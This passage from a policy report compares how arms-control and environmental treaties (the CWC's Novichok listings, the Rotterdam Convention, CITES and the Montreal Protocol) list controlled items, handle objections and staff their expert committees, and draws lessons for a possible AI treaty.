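No member can opt out of a CWC listing, so Russia's only formal way to reopen the matter was to object. Its objection gave the two sides seven months to negotiate. They held consultations that included OPCW staff, and in September Russia submitted a modified proposal, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia had dropped the group of chemicals that failed the guidelines, but it still wanted to merge the two proposals into one amendment, which the other three sponsors refused. On 27 November the Conference adopted the proposals by consensus, as separate decisions but with a single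 stroke of the gavel. In *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Daryl Kimball writes that Russia changed its position because the other states accepted its alternative proposal.

Russia also secured the listing of two families of carbamates that it had proposed. These are a different kind of toxic chemical from Novichoks, and they had appeared in patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. Their inclusion may have been a diplomatic point scored against Washington, but the bargaining probably improved the list. The Scientific Advisory Board had noted reports of the carbamates' high toxicity in 2011, and the Council had seen no obstacle to listing them.

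The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified members on 10 December 2019 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019). Kelle incorrectly gives the date as 20 June 2020. The objections added about eight months to a procedure that would otherwise have taken one year.

After that date, governments had to declare the new chemicals and destroy any weapons stocks of them, which went beyond the general ban on using them, according to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020). The OPCW also added data on some of the chemicals to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples, which partly fixed the weakness the board had pointed out in 2012. It is unclear how many states had anything to declare. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook of scheduled chemicals includes 84 chemicals from the new Schedule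 1 entries, according to the Indian authority's page on the *Handbook on Chemicals*.

### Three hundred billion chemicals or seven

The joint and Russian proposals overlapped, but their authors had drafted them very differently. The joint proposal described two families by a common core and a range of permitted variations. Kelle estimates the number of possible chemicals by multiplying the options at the places where the molecule may vary:

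880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

That is about 300 billion, not counting some kinds of variation. Once those and the chemicals' salts are included, the number has no theoretical limit. Russia's two matching entries allowed so little variation that they covered only seven chemicals, six in one and one in the other. All seven fell within the joint proposal's families, so the OPCW's staff put Russia's examples under the broader entries when they combined the texts.

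Russia criticised the joint proposal because some of the 300 billion chemicals it covered might not be very toxic. This is almost certainly true, since nobody has made or tested more than a tiny fraction of them. The objection would be stronger if industry used these chemicals, but the advisory board had found no industrial use for them. Listing a harmless chemical on Schedule 1 does almost no harm if nobody makes or wants it. Listing a whole family would be harder to justify if it included useful products (a later section discusses the choice between single items and whole classes).

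Broad drafting also helped with secrecy. Governments worried throughout the negotiations that discussing the agents would spread knowledge of how to make them. The example chemicals in the joint proposal had not been linked to Novichoks in the open literature, and the proposal did not identify the Salisbury agent. A broad entry could cover that agent without pointing to it, which an entry for a single chemical can't do. Governments that wanted to list a dangerous AI technique would face a similar difficulty, since a precise entry would show readers what to look for.

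Academic researchers raised a different criticism, that both proposals might leave out other types of Novichok, and it proved correct within months.

### The agent used on Alexei Navalny

Navalny fell ill in Russia on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, and doctors in Berlin treated him. Germany asked the OPCW for help on 4 September (OPCW, *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out*, 2020). His blood and urine contained traces of a nerve agent structurally similar to chemicals in two of the new entries. That October, the OPCW (2020) confirmed that the agent itself was not in the Annex on Chemicals.

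The gap came from how governments had drafted those two entries. The one from the joint proposal covered a broad family of chemicals, while the one from Russia's proposal named a single chemical. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control* explains that the 2019 changes concentrated on agents with one type of chemical branch, while Navalny's apparently had another. If governments had listed the second type as a family too, the entry would probably have covered his agent. The 2019 amendment appears to be the only change to the schedules so far, so the gap is probably still open.

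Kelle concludes from the case that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He still considers the schedules useful for verification, but not enough to deal with the threat of chemical weapons. The James Martin Center argues that every Novichok, listed or not, is already illegal under the CWC because none has a legitimate use. It still favours wider schedule entries because they would make verification and export controls easier.

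The two positions overlap, because Kelle also relies on the general ban. He is concerned with how officials can apply it. National officials who enforce the treaty tend to work from lists, and entries that describe families of chemicals close gaps but make a list harder to use. A chemist can compare a molecule with the description of a family, while an official without that training may be unable to tell whether a substance is on the schedules. Software could do the comparison, but somebody would have to make it usable for non-chemists, and governments would have to agree on how to test it.

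Kelle wanted the members to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion around their 2023 review conference and to make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. The negotiators of the 1980s had mainly been thinking of armies. He argues that if governments find that nerve agents work well for assassinations, the norm against possessing and using chemical weapons could erode.

The dispute over the Navalny poisoning suggests that a fuller list would have made little difference to how it unfolded. Russia first proposed a visit by an OPCW team, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, the treaty's procedure for clarifying doubts about compliance. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address the questions. The following month 55 members repeated the request, but they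 did not demand a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool, which lets inspectors visit a site at another member's request. None of these steps depended on whether the agent was on a schedule. A government prepared to poison someone with a banned weapon is also unlikely to declare its stocks because a new entry requires it to.

A wider entry helps laboratories, customs officers and companies in countries that want to comply. The gap in the schedules meant less information and fewer inspections, but the poisoning was still illegal under the general ban. Under an AI treaty with a list but no general ban, a developer could legally use a slight variation on a listed method until governments amended the list.

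### AI and chemicals that nobody has made yet

How quickly the schedules go out of date depends partly on how quickly chemists can find new toxic chemicals. In 2012, drug companies were building ever larger databases of new compounds, some of which could be highly toxic. The Scientific Advisory Board did not think the risk was growing in proportion, because turning a toxic compound into a weapon would still take a great deal of work.

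A working group of the same board expressed more concern in *Artificial Intelligence*, which the OPCW published in March 2026. The group found that AI tools were already speeding up the search for ways to make chemicals and helping chemists predict toxicity. It said the OPCW could use such tools to anticipate threats that "may not be explicitly captured by existing schedules", but that others could misuse them to design or modify toxic chemicals faster and with less expertise.

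The group also expects AI to change what inspectors should look for. Automated laboratories, some of which people can operate remotely, need fewer skilled chemists on site, so some of the usual signs of a weapons programme could change if these laboratories spread. They are still found mostly in advanced research settings, but commercial versions are becoming easier to buy. The group wants the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with member states. It concludes that the technology is changing too fast for a single assessment to remain sufficient, and suggests regular reviews by staff and outside experts.

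Its recommendations cover five areas: monitoring AI, outreach, verification, the OPCW's readiness, and help for member states. They don't include expanding the schedules. That seems reasonable, because software can propose new molecules far faster than 193 governments can agree on entries, and the general-purpose criterion already covers any molecule made as a weapon. Governments could still list an agent that exists only as a prediction, since close resemblance to a listed chemical can justify a listing under the Schedule 1 guidelines, but they would first have to decide how much of the prediction to publish.

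## What happens when governments reject the experts' advice?

Expert committees can only recommend a listing, and each treaty's decision rules determine what happens when some governments object. The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus, which a few states have used to keep one form of asbestos off the list since 2006. CITES members can outvote a minority that objects, but they can also reject the experts' advice, and any state on the losing side can exempt itself from the decision. Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority can bind every member, but only to tighter limits on substances that members already control.

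### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention's expert body, the Chemical Review Committee, has a narrower job than the Stockholm committee. It only checks governments' notices of their own bans and restrictions against the treaty's criteria, and does not itself assess how dangerous a chemical is. If notices from two regions pass, it drafts a guidance document for importing countries and recommends the chemical for Annex III, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

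The committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, at its first meeting in February 2005. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page, it had notices and supporting papers from Australia, Chile and the European Community, among others. Chrysotile is a mineral fibre used in cement pipes and roofing, and breathing it in can cause cancer. The treaty's list already covered the other types of asbestos. In 2006 the COP agreed that chrysotile met all the criteria but did not list it. Chrysotile has been on the agenda of every conference since then, ten in a row up to May 2025, without being listed.

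The objectors have changed. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). In 2025 the opponents were Russia, Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Laos, while Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 May 2025* (2025). Iran, an objector in 2006, now spoke in favour, along with 33 other delegations. Those changes of mind might have settled the matter under a two-thirds rule, but they made no difference under consensus because some countries still objected.

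Russia and Kyrgyzstan told the 2025 conference that there was no evidence of harm from chrysotile, and Kazakhstan said the evidence was insufficient. This argument is weak: after an earlier attempt to list chrysotile failed, Thomas Kraus, a specialist in occupational medicine who has advised the World Health Organization, told Chemistry World that every type of asbestos is harmful (*Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*). The argument is also irrelevant under this treaty, where the test is whether governments in different regions have restricted the substance on adequate grounds. When four states asked for an assessment of new data in 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2023) noted that the criteria make no provision for one.

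India, Belarus, Laos and Kyrgyzstan said more frankly that they objected because chrysotile matters to their economies. Economic importance isn't among the criteria either, but a state can withhold consensus without a valid reason.

A blocked listing may even do some harm. The aid group Solidar Suisse and several unions told the conference that the industry cites chrysotile's absence from the list as a sign that people can use it safely. If so, importing countries are getting the opposite of the warning the experts recommended.

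### Why governments resist a duty to share information

An Annex III listing requires governments to tell one another about shipments of a chemical but doesn't ban it, so it is odd that they fight so hard over listings. In 2025 the COP listed two of ten candidates, the pesticide carbosulfan and certain concentrated formulations of the pesticide fenthion. It postponed decisions on chrysotile, mercury and six entries for pesticides. One of the six was chlorpyrifos, which many of the same governments had agreed to eliminate under the Stockholm Convention only days before, with a long list of exemptions.

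The objectors mainly oppose listings because of how others use the list. FAO's code of conduct on pesticides classifies anything in Annex III as highly hazardous, and a separate global framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina says private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, so farmers who use the chemical lose access to markets. Other governments fear higher prices and shortages.

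There is little evidence for these effects. One delegate cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected pesticide prices or trade, according to the draft record of the meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). Observers added that the main certification schemes already classed the blocked chemicals as hazardous. This doesn't rule out an effect in particular markets. Brazil wanted FAO and the World Health Organization to consider removing the link between the list and the "highly hazardous" label. An AI list meant only to trigger reporting could meet the same resistance if insurers or customers used it as a blacklist.

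The two successes suggest that offering alternatives can shift some blocking states. Countries that used carbosulfan and fenthion had held up their listing, whereas producer countries are responsible for nearly all the remaining blocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. African governments had relied on fenthion to kill quelea, small birds that eat grain crops. The secretariat had recently run a webinar on other ways to control the birds, and one observer wondered whether this help had changed minds. Two cases don't prove much, but it makes sense that a state that uses a chemical will drop its objection once it has an alternative, which gives a state that sells the chemical no reason to do the same.

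Once all parties agree to a listing, it takes effect quickly and applies to all of them. The Rotterdam Convention's Conference of the Parties adopted the carbosulfan listing on 6 May 2025, and the decision became binding on every party on 22 October.

### Attempts to get round the veto

In October 2016 twelve African states proposed changing Article 22, which contains the consensus rule. The COP did not finish discussing the proposal in 2017, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* page.

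Switzerland, Australia and Mali then tried to get around the rule by proposing a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the COP could not agree to list. Members that ratified the change could add a chemical to Annex VIII by a three-fourths vote, and the information and consent procedure would apply among them. Other members could continue to use Annex III alone. Mali later withdrew its sponsorship, but twelve more states joined as sponsors.

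The vote came on the last day of the 2023 conference, after Russia had twice appealed against holding it and lost both appeals in secret ballots. The new annex was meant to stop a small minority from blocking listings. Of the 132 members voting, 92 supported it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023). That is 70%, and an amendment needed 75%, or 99 votes, so the proposal failed.

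Some opponents of the change had arguments that deserve an answer. An observer from the United States, which is not a member, warned that a vote despite substantial opposition would set a troubling precedent, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). There is also a practical reason for consensus. Annex III puts duties on exporting states and allows no opt-out. Those states have the information and control the shipments, so a listing they reject may achieve little.

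Annex VIII would not have solved that problem, because Russia and Kazakhstan, two of the largest chrysotile producers, could have declined to ratify it. It would also have been slow to start. According to the sponsors' brochure (Rotterdam Convention, 2023), three-fourths of the members, then 124 states, had to ratify the amendment before it took effect for anyone. Its main benefit would have been to let willing countries use the full procedure among themselves for chemicals such as paraquat, a weedkiller that many of them have banned.

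Kazakhstan proposed a different change in 2025, which would have let the COP drop an agenda item that three ordinary meetings had failed to settle. The rule would have taken chrysotile off the agenda for good, rewarding the states that had blocked its listing. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. Brazil's plan for a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness also failed. The COP agreed only to more training for the review committee, although several delegates pointed out that listings were being blocked in the COP itself.

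Governments can take some of the steps a listing would require even when a chemical isn't listed. Since 2006 the COP has encouraged members to share what they know about chrysotile, and the secretariat publishes what they send. The EU already asks for any importing country's explicit consent before it exports chlorpyrifos there. But these steps are voluntary, and the countries that take them are mostly those that would have voted for the listing.

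### How CITES members vote

Under CITES, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a proposal, so no single state can block it. A committee of the whole conference debates each proposal, and the full session then confirms or reverses the result.

The treaty's criteria are only a sentence or two long, so members have spelled them out in Resolution Conf. 9.24, first adopted in 1994. For Appendix I, a species must be in trade and have a small population, a restricted range or a marked decline. As a general guide, a marked decline means that numbers have fallen to between 5% and 30% of their earlier level, or by half within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A species can qualify for Appendix II on biological grounds if it would soon meet the Appendix I criteria without regulation, or if regulation is needed to keep harvesting from reducing its numbers to a level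 that might threaten its survival. A species can also go on Appendix II because inspectors cannot tell it apart from one already on it.

Governments get advice from several sources before they vote. The CITES Secretariat recommends for or against each proposal. IUCN, the international conservation union, and TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, publish a joint analysis of whether each species meets the listing criteria. For commercially caught fish and other aquatic animals, FAO convenes a panel of outside experts.

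These advisers do not always agree. FAO's panels have looked for a measured decline under both biological routes to Appendix II, while the Secretariat has read the harvesting route as allowing more judgement. In 2022 the panel found that many of the aquatic proposals failed the criteria, but the Secretariat advised members to accept them, as FAO (2023) reported with evident frustration. Members adopted all six. "The experts' advice" is therefore harder to identify under CITES than under Stockholm or Rotterdam, where one committee advises the COP.

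### Sharks and eels in Samarkand

The conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025 shows how much freedom governments have. Members considered 50 proposals, held 46 votes across all business and added 77 species to the appendices, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).

FAO's panel of 39 experts had examined about 100 aquatic species that summer and unanimously found that only one, a sea cucumber, met the criteria. None of the 68 sharks, nine rays or 17 eels did (Friedman, 2025). Governments then passed every shark and ray proposal, covering more than 70 species, according to SeafoodSource's *CITES adds broad protections for sharks, nixes proposals on eels*. The whale shark and the manta and devil rays went to Appendix I, and EnviroNews Nigeria's *COP20 CITES decisions on trade regulation imminent for big cats* reports that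 the decisions on the whale shark and manta rays needed no vote.

By contrast, members voted 100 to 35, with eight abstentions, against an eel proposal from the EU and Panama. The European eel has been on Appendix II for years, and the proposal would have added the rest of its genus. The EU and Panama argued mainly that officials could not reliably tell the species apart, and they offered to delay the listing by 18 months, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Japan, which imports eels to meet demand at home, told the meeting that both FAO and the Secretariat had found that the Japanese and American eels did not meet the criteria, according to AgNavigator's *'Not supported by science'* (2025). FishSec, a campaign group, maintains in *Proposal to list all anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025) that both species qualify in their own right.

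The panel gave the same verdict on sharks and eels, so its advice cannot explain why governments listed the sharks but not the eels. Delegates cited the science against the eel proposal, but the same meeting set aside the panel's findings on sharks. Commercial interests probably explain part of the difference, and the Secretariat's support for the panel on eels may explain some of it too.

The International Coalition of Fisheries Associations told World Fishing that CITES had promised in a 2006 agreement with FAO to respect FAO's expertise on aquatic species, and was breaking that promise. The coalition has an obvious interest in fewer listings. Still, it is fair to ask governments that overrule a unanimous panel to explain why, and CITES does not require them to. They can even vote in secret, as they did when they rejected proposals to reopen limited trade in ivory and rhino horn.

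Majority voting also leaves room for bargaining. Guggul is a critically endangered shrub whose resin is used in incense and traditional medicine. The committee voted down its listing because of worries about enforcement. Pakistan then offered to exclude finished products ready for retail sale, and the full session adopted the amended proposal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Pakistan had to win over only enough objectors to reach two-thirds, rather than all of them as consensus would have required.

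### The price of outvoting a minority

States that lost a vote in Samarkand had 90 days to enter a reservation, and most of the new listings took effect on 5 March 2026 for states that had not entered one.

One country's reservation does little damage when all its trading partners still require CITES paperwork, but the damage is greater when the buyer and seller both have reservations. Iceland and Japan each hold one on fin whales, which are on Appendix I, and Icelandic companies have legally exported fin whale meat to Japan despite the ban on commercial trade. The majority could list the whales without either country's agreement, but the listing did not bind the states whose trade the majority most wanted to stop.

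### Does a CITES listing help the species?

Critics of CITES argue that governments could follow its criteria perfectly and still make poor decisions. *Think Before You Act* (Cooney et al., 2021) points out that the criteria cover whether a species is threatened and in trade, but not whether listing it would help. The treaty is based on the assumption that a threatened species will benefit from trade controls.

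Their clearest example is the giraffe, which CITES members put on Appendix II in 2019. The main threats to giraffes are habitat loss, civil unrest and hunting for local use. International trade is small, and the countries that legally export giraffe products have stable or growing giraffe populations, so export permits seem unlikely to help.

Controls can also backfire. The Philippines responded to the Appendix II listing of seahorses by banning all trade in them, although Appendix II permits sustainable trade. Fishers kept catching seahorses and sold them on a black market. Prices appear to have risen, new fishers joined in, and local people lost trust in the agencies and charities managing the coast.

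Cooney and colleagues support trade bans in some circumstances. They credit one with helping to save the vicuña, a small relative of the llama, when poaching was out of control and nobody had a working model of legal trade. Once numbers had recovered, governments reopened trade under a system that paid local communities. They think a ban works best when international trade is the main threat, the species is in trouble everywhere it lives, trade is doing no good anywhere, and governments have a realistic plan for what comes next. They want proposals to state what a listing should achieve and how, and the people who live alongside the animals to have a formal say.

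Defenders of the present criteria reply that CITES should decide on biology alone, because debates about livelihoods and markets would make it less scientific. They have a point, since predictions about poachers and prices are much less certain than population counts, and an exporting country could use them to argue against any listing. The Stockholm Convention's committee does consider costs and alternatives, yet governments still brought many new requests for exemptions to the COP in 2025, after the committee had finished its review. But governments at CITES meetings already argue about livelihoods and enforcement, and leaving these subjects out of the criteria mostly means that nobody has to produce evidence about them.

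Researchers still dispute whether CITES works overall. In *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES*, Challender, 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues (2025) find few cases in which the treaty has clearly protected a species from overexploitation over a long period. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2023) found that populations of listed vertebrates had grown, but Challender and colleagues object that other conservation work may have caused the growth credited to CITES. They accept that regulation, including CITES, seems to have helped manta rays in Indonesia somewhat. Their article isn't an independent check on the earlier critique, since Daniel Challender and Steven Broad worked on both.

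Part of the problem is weak national laws. In 2023, only 60% of CITES members had laws that met the treaty's minimum standards, up about nine percentage points in twenty years. A better listing decision would change little in a country without a law to enforce it.

### Binding everyone under the Montreal Protocol

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed substance through an "adjustment", which no member can opt out of. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment. Since the early 1990s, that two-thirds has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. This condition replaced one that gave weight to the largest consumers of the chemicals.

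Members began using this power almost at once, and no parliament had to ratify the changes. In 1990 they replaced the original target of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by ten years.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust its limits by majority vote, but they have always done so by consensus, so the voting rule has never forced a limit on an unwilling state. The rule may still have helped them agree, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to negotiate. Money probably mattered as well. A fund set up under the protocol pays developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, whereas the Rotterdam Convention has no financial mechanism.

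The power covers only substances already on the list. HFCs, the next generation of refrigerants, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. To control them, the members had to add a new group of substances through an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. China and India joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022. From 2033, states that have joined may not trade HFCs with states that have not.

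| Rule | Who can stop a decision | Whom it binds | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, new entry in Annex III | Any member | All members | Under six months for carbosulfan |
| CITES, change to Appendix I or II | More than a third of those voting | All members without a reservation | Normally 90 days |
| Montreal, adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | All members | Six months from notice |
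| Montreal, amendment for new substances | More than a third of those voting | States that ratify | Just over two years for Kigali |

None of these rules is fast and binding on every member while also letting each state refuse. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a single state can block a listing for all members before it is adopted, which slows the process. Under CITES, a state can exempt itself after a listing is adopted, so the listing may not bind every member. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol are fast and bind all members because states consented earlier, when they ratified controls on that group of chemicals.

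They could accept majority rule because they knew the worst that a majority could impose, which was a complete and early end to a known set of products. A state deciding whether to accept majority rule over AI would want to know its worst case too. It could estimate the cost of lowering an existing treaty cap on the computation used to train a model, but not the cost of a power to restrict any capability that experts might one day consider dangerous.

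## Who sits on the committees, and how much influence does industry have?

The Montreal Protocol's members relied on engineers' advice when they tightened their limits, and some of those engineers worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. The Stockholm Convention's experts are supposed to work free of commercial pressure. Industry has caused problems under both treaties. Some of the worst came after the experts had finished their work, when governments granted exemptions that the experts had judged unnecessary or had never seen.

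### How four bodies choose their experts

Governments nominate the Stockholm committee's 31 experts by region, and the COP appoints them. The Stockholm Convention's decision *SC-1/8*, which contains the committee's conflict-of-interest rules, gives governments "primary responsibility" for screening their own nominees. Experts must declare any patents, shares, jobs, paid research or grants that link them, their partners or their offices to a company with an interest in the subject, or to one of its competitors.

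The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has about 20 members, and the committees under it, which cover uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression, have about 20 each. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* allows members to work for companies, but they may not represent a government while serving or take instructions from governments or companies.

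In 2025, for example, Takeshi Eriguchi, a senior manager at the Japanese company AGC, co-chaired the committee on medical uses and chemicals. AGC makes HCFCs and HFCs, which the protocol controls, and newer replacements for them, and it paid for his participation. Adam Chattaway, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, worked for Collins Aerospace, which makes fire-suppression systems for aircraft and paid most of his costs. Their signed declarations are public on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page.

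| Rule | Stockholm committee | Montreal panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The COP, from government nominees | The protocol's members, from government nominees; committee co-chairs appoint most of the technical committees |
| Current government representatives | Not barred | Barred |
| Past jobs and research funding | Declared for the past four years | Not a conflict once they have ended |
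| Who can see the declarations | The secretariat and, where necessary, the COP and its bodies | Anyone |
| Outsiders at meetings | Observers attend and speak | No observers, but anyone can submit evidence and the panel may invite them to present it |
| Who can exclude a member over a conflict | The COP, under the original rules | Three-fourths of the other panel members |

Stockholm's rules are stricter than Montreal's about ties to companies but looser about ties to governments. Excluding a member under Stockholm's original rule was slow because the COP meets only every two years. The committee later recommended that members hold a closed session on conflicts of interest before each meeting, according to the Stockholm Convention. If a conflict came up, the chair would consult the COP's president and the treaty's executive secretary about whether the member should take part.

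The other two bodies each answer to the head of an international organisation. Governments nominate candidates for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, but the Director-General appoints its 25 members, who serve as individuals. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews drugs for the UN drug treaties, and WHO's Director-General picks its members from standing panels of experts. They declare their interests to WHO and may not take instructions from governments. These arrangements make it harder for a government to control an expert's conclusions, although governments still decide what to do with the advice.

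### National interests

Stockholm's declaration form mostly covers commercial ties. An official whose ministry promotes the chemical industry may have little to report, except in response to a general question about anything else that could affect objectivity. The gap is serious because a government can have as much at stake in a product as the company that makes it. India was the largest producer of endosulfan when the Indian member opposed its listing, and the committee had to vote.

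It is hard to tell from a case like that whether a member is protecting an industry, because experts from a producing country may know more than their colleagues about how farmers use a product and what would replace it. Members don't always take their home industry's side. In 2025 Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan asked industry how it planned to reduce the amount of perfluorooctyl iodide, a listed chemical, left in a processing aid that drug companies use to make inhalers. Sites in Japan produce both the iodide and the processing aid, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

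### Too much industry or too little?

At the same meeting, 109 observers from 56 entities outnumbered the 30 members present by more than three to one. The observers also included government officials and campaigners, so that figure is a poor measure of industry's influence. Companies and trade associations often gave the committee useful information. The International Council of Chemical Associations, for example, presented a database of 13,375 chemicals, 4,549 of which it had confirmed as plastic additives now on the market. Industry was also the committee's only source for some of its information on how manufacturers use UV-328.

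Several members thought they heard too little from industry. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, said that several sectors stayed away and that the committee usually heard from only some industry groups. He also recalled a case in which the committee left data supplied by industry out of its evaluation.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of the extra uses that governments requested at the 2025 COP fell into two groups. The committee did not know about some of them when it made its recommendation, and better data collection might have caught those. It had already examined the others and judged them unnecessary, so more data would probably not have stopped governments from requesting them.

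Industry representatives replied that companies often don't know what is in their own products. A car has about 9,000 components, and carmakers said suppliers had no legal duty to track some of the chlorinated paraffins in them. An aerospace association said its members' first internal reviews tend to find many uses of a chemical, and that the number falls once they talk to suppliers. The association therefore thinks the committee's third round is too short. Seppälä and a Canadian observer also saw benefits in allowing two years for some chemicals.

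Committee members were unsure whether they had failed to reach some industries or whether those industries preferred not to take part. Both are plausible, and the rules do little to reward early disclosure. A company that reports a use during the review risks a finding that alternatives exist. If it waits, its government can still ask the COP for an exemption. An American observer pointed out that the convention doesn't require governments to justify the request. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said data was easier to collect once the law required companies to provide it, as he had found with MCCPs. But under the Stockholm procedure, that requirement often begins only when the chemical is listed.

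### What the Montreal panel's record shows

People who want to keep industry off the committees argue that companies exaggerate how hard it would be to give up a product. Others reply that outsiders can't tell when companies are exaggerating. The American experience with CFCs supports both arguments. Around 1980, studies by the Rand Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences relied partly on industry surveys and interviews to estimate how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. Rand put the maximum at 25% at any price, and the Academy at 50%. Within two decades, industrialised countries had almost entirely stopped using them. Edward Parson explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that people who favoured deeper cuts at the time lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry.

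The Montreal Protocol's members set up the panel as a compromise, keeping CFC producers off the main panel but letting them join its technical committees, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* by the sociologist Brian Gareau (2010). The committees first considered whether substitutes worked, leaving costs aside. They came close to consensus that users could give up CFCs in almost every application. The panel's leaders had expected the producers to obstruct the work, but the producers didn't do so once they had joined.

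The largest producers had good reasons to cooperate. They were developing HCFCs to replace CFCs, with returns up to ten times as high. Tighter rules also favoured big companies that could afford the research, and the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. The science probably mattered too, since Gareau thinks companies such as DuPont would have resisted longer if their own chief scientists hadn't been convinced by it. But HCFCs also destroy ozone, at 2–10% of the rate of CFCs.

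The committee on halons, which are used to fight fires, was more cautious. It couldn't agree on a full phase-out and suggested cutting production by 60%. Yet halon production ended by 1993, earlier than CFC production and before companies had fully commercialised the substitutes. Users had found they could stop needless discharges and manage existing stocks better, because only a small share of the halon they bought was used on real fires. People who maintained the equipment were well placed to notice this, which an outside chemist could easily have missed.

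The main evidence against giving industry a seat comes from the case of methyl bromide, a gas growers use to sterilise soil. Its producers sat on the 65-member technical committee from the start, and they had no plans to sell alternatives. In 1994 manufacturers and many users fought for a report concluding that no alternatives existed. They attacked the final version, which found that less than 10% of use lacked an alternative. A year later, most members thought production could be halved by 2001, but one minority thought it could be phased out completely by then and another thought it could be cut by only a few percent.

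The main panel recommended making the committee smaller and considering whether its experts represented companies that sold alternatives to methyl bromide. By 1998 the committee was reporting that alternatives existed for 95% of uses and that no crop needed the gas. In 2003 it found that strawberry and tomato growers could replace methyl bromide in every use at a workable cost.

Governments allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, the year its phase-out was supposed to be complete. A government seeking an exemption had only to find that losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption", whereas the rules for CFCs had required a use to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. The United States based its case on work that economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, did with financial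 support from the California Strawberry Commission. It also warned that the treaty could lose support at home if the request was refused. By 2009 the country held more than 90% of the world's exemptions for methyl bromide.

Gareau attributes much of the difference between CFCs and methyl bromide to what the producers had to sell. His explanation is persuasive, but other things differed too. Methyl bromide's users were farmers rather than manufacturers, and its exemption rule was much looser. The committee also reached a clear answer despite the obstruction, so governments were largely responsible for the final failure. Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, calls this an abuse that has occurred only once in the protocol's history.

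Supporters of the Montreal model value that expert advice reaches governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience" (*Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*). That protects the advice but doesn't make governments follow it. The record supports having industry engineers on the committees, as long as some work for companies that would gain from a limit. Declaring interests matters more if it has consequences. On the methyl bromide committee, the extent of a member's conflict of interest determines whether and how that member can help judge exemption requests, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

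### Who could staff an AI committee?

Expertise in AI is probably even more concentrated than expertise in refrigerants was. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, control much of the computing power, and have test results they don't publish. Academics know the general methods but often can't examine the newest models closely. The UN's scientific panel on AI (described in a later section) has to draw on the same small group of experts.

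A large developer might support a listing that costs its smaller rivals more, or one that restricts open-weight models, which compete with its own products. The big CFC producers gained from regulation in a similar way, so a committee would need to ask who benefits when industry agrees with it. Other listings would leave developers without a substitute to sell. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and removing that ability could remove much of what customers pay for. In those cases, developers would probably behave more like the methyl bromide producers.

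Disclosure would be the easiest safeguard to adopt, and Montreal's published declarations are a better model than Stockholm's restricted ones. Governments would learn who has a stake, though disclosure wouldn't reduce that stake. The rules would also need to cover future jobs, since an academic who hopes to join an AI company next year may be reluctant to offend it. Stockholm's form covers current job negotiations and Montreal's rules cover a pending application, but neither treats the hope of a job as a conflict.

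Confidentiality is another difficulty. Montreal's rules let a member withhold commercial or national-security information, but then exclude that member completely from discussions and decisions on related topics. That is sensible for refrigerants, but on an AI committee it could exclude the people who had seen the most important test results.

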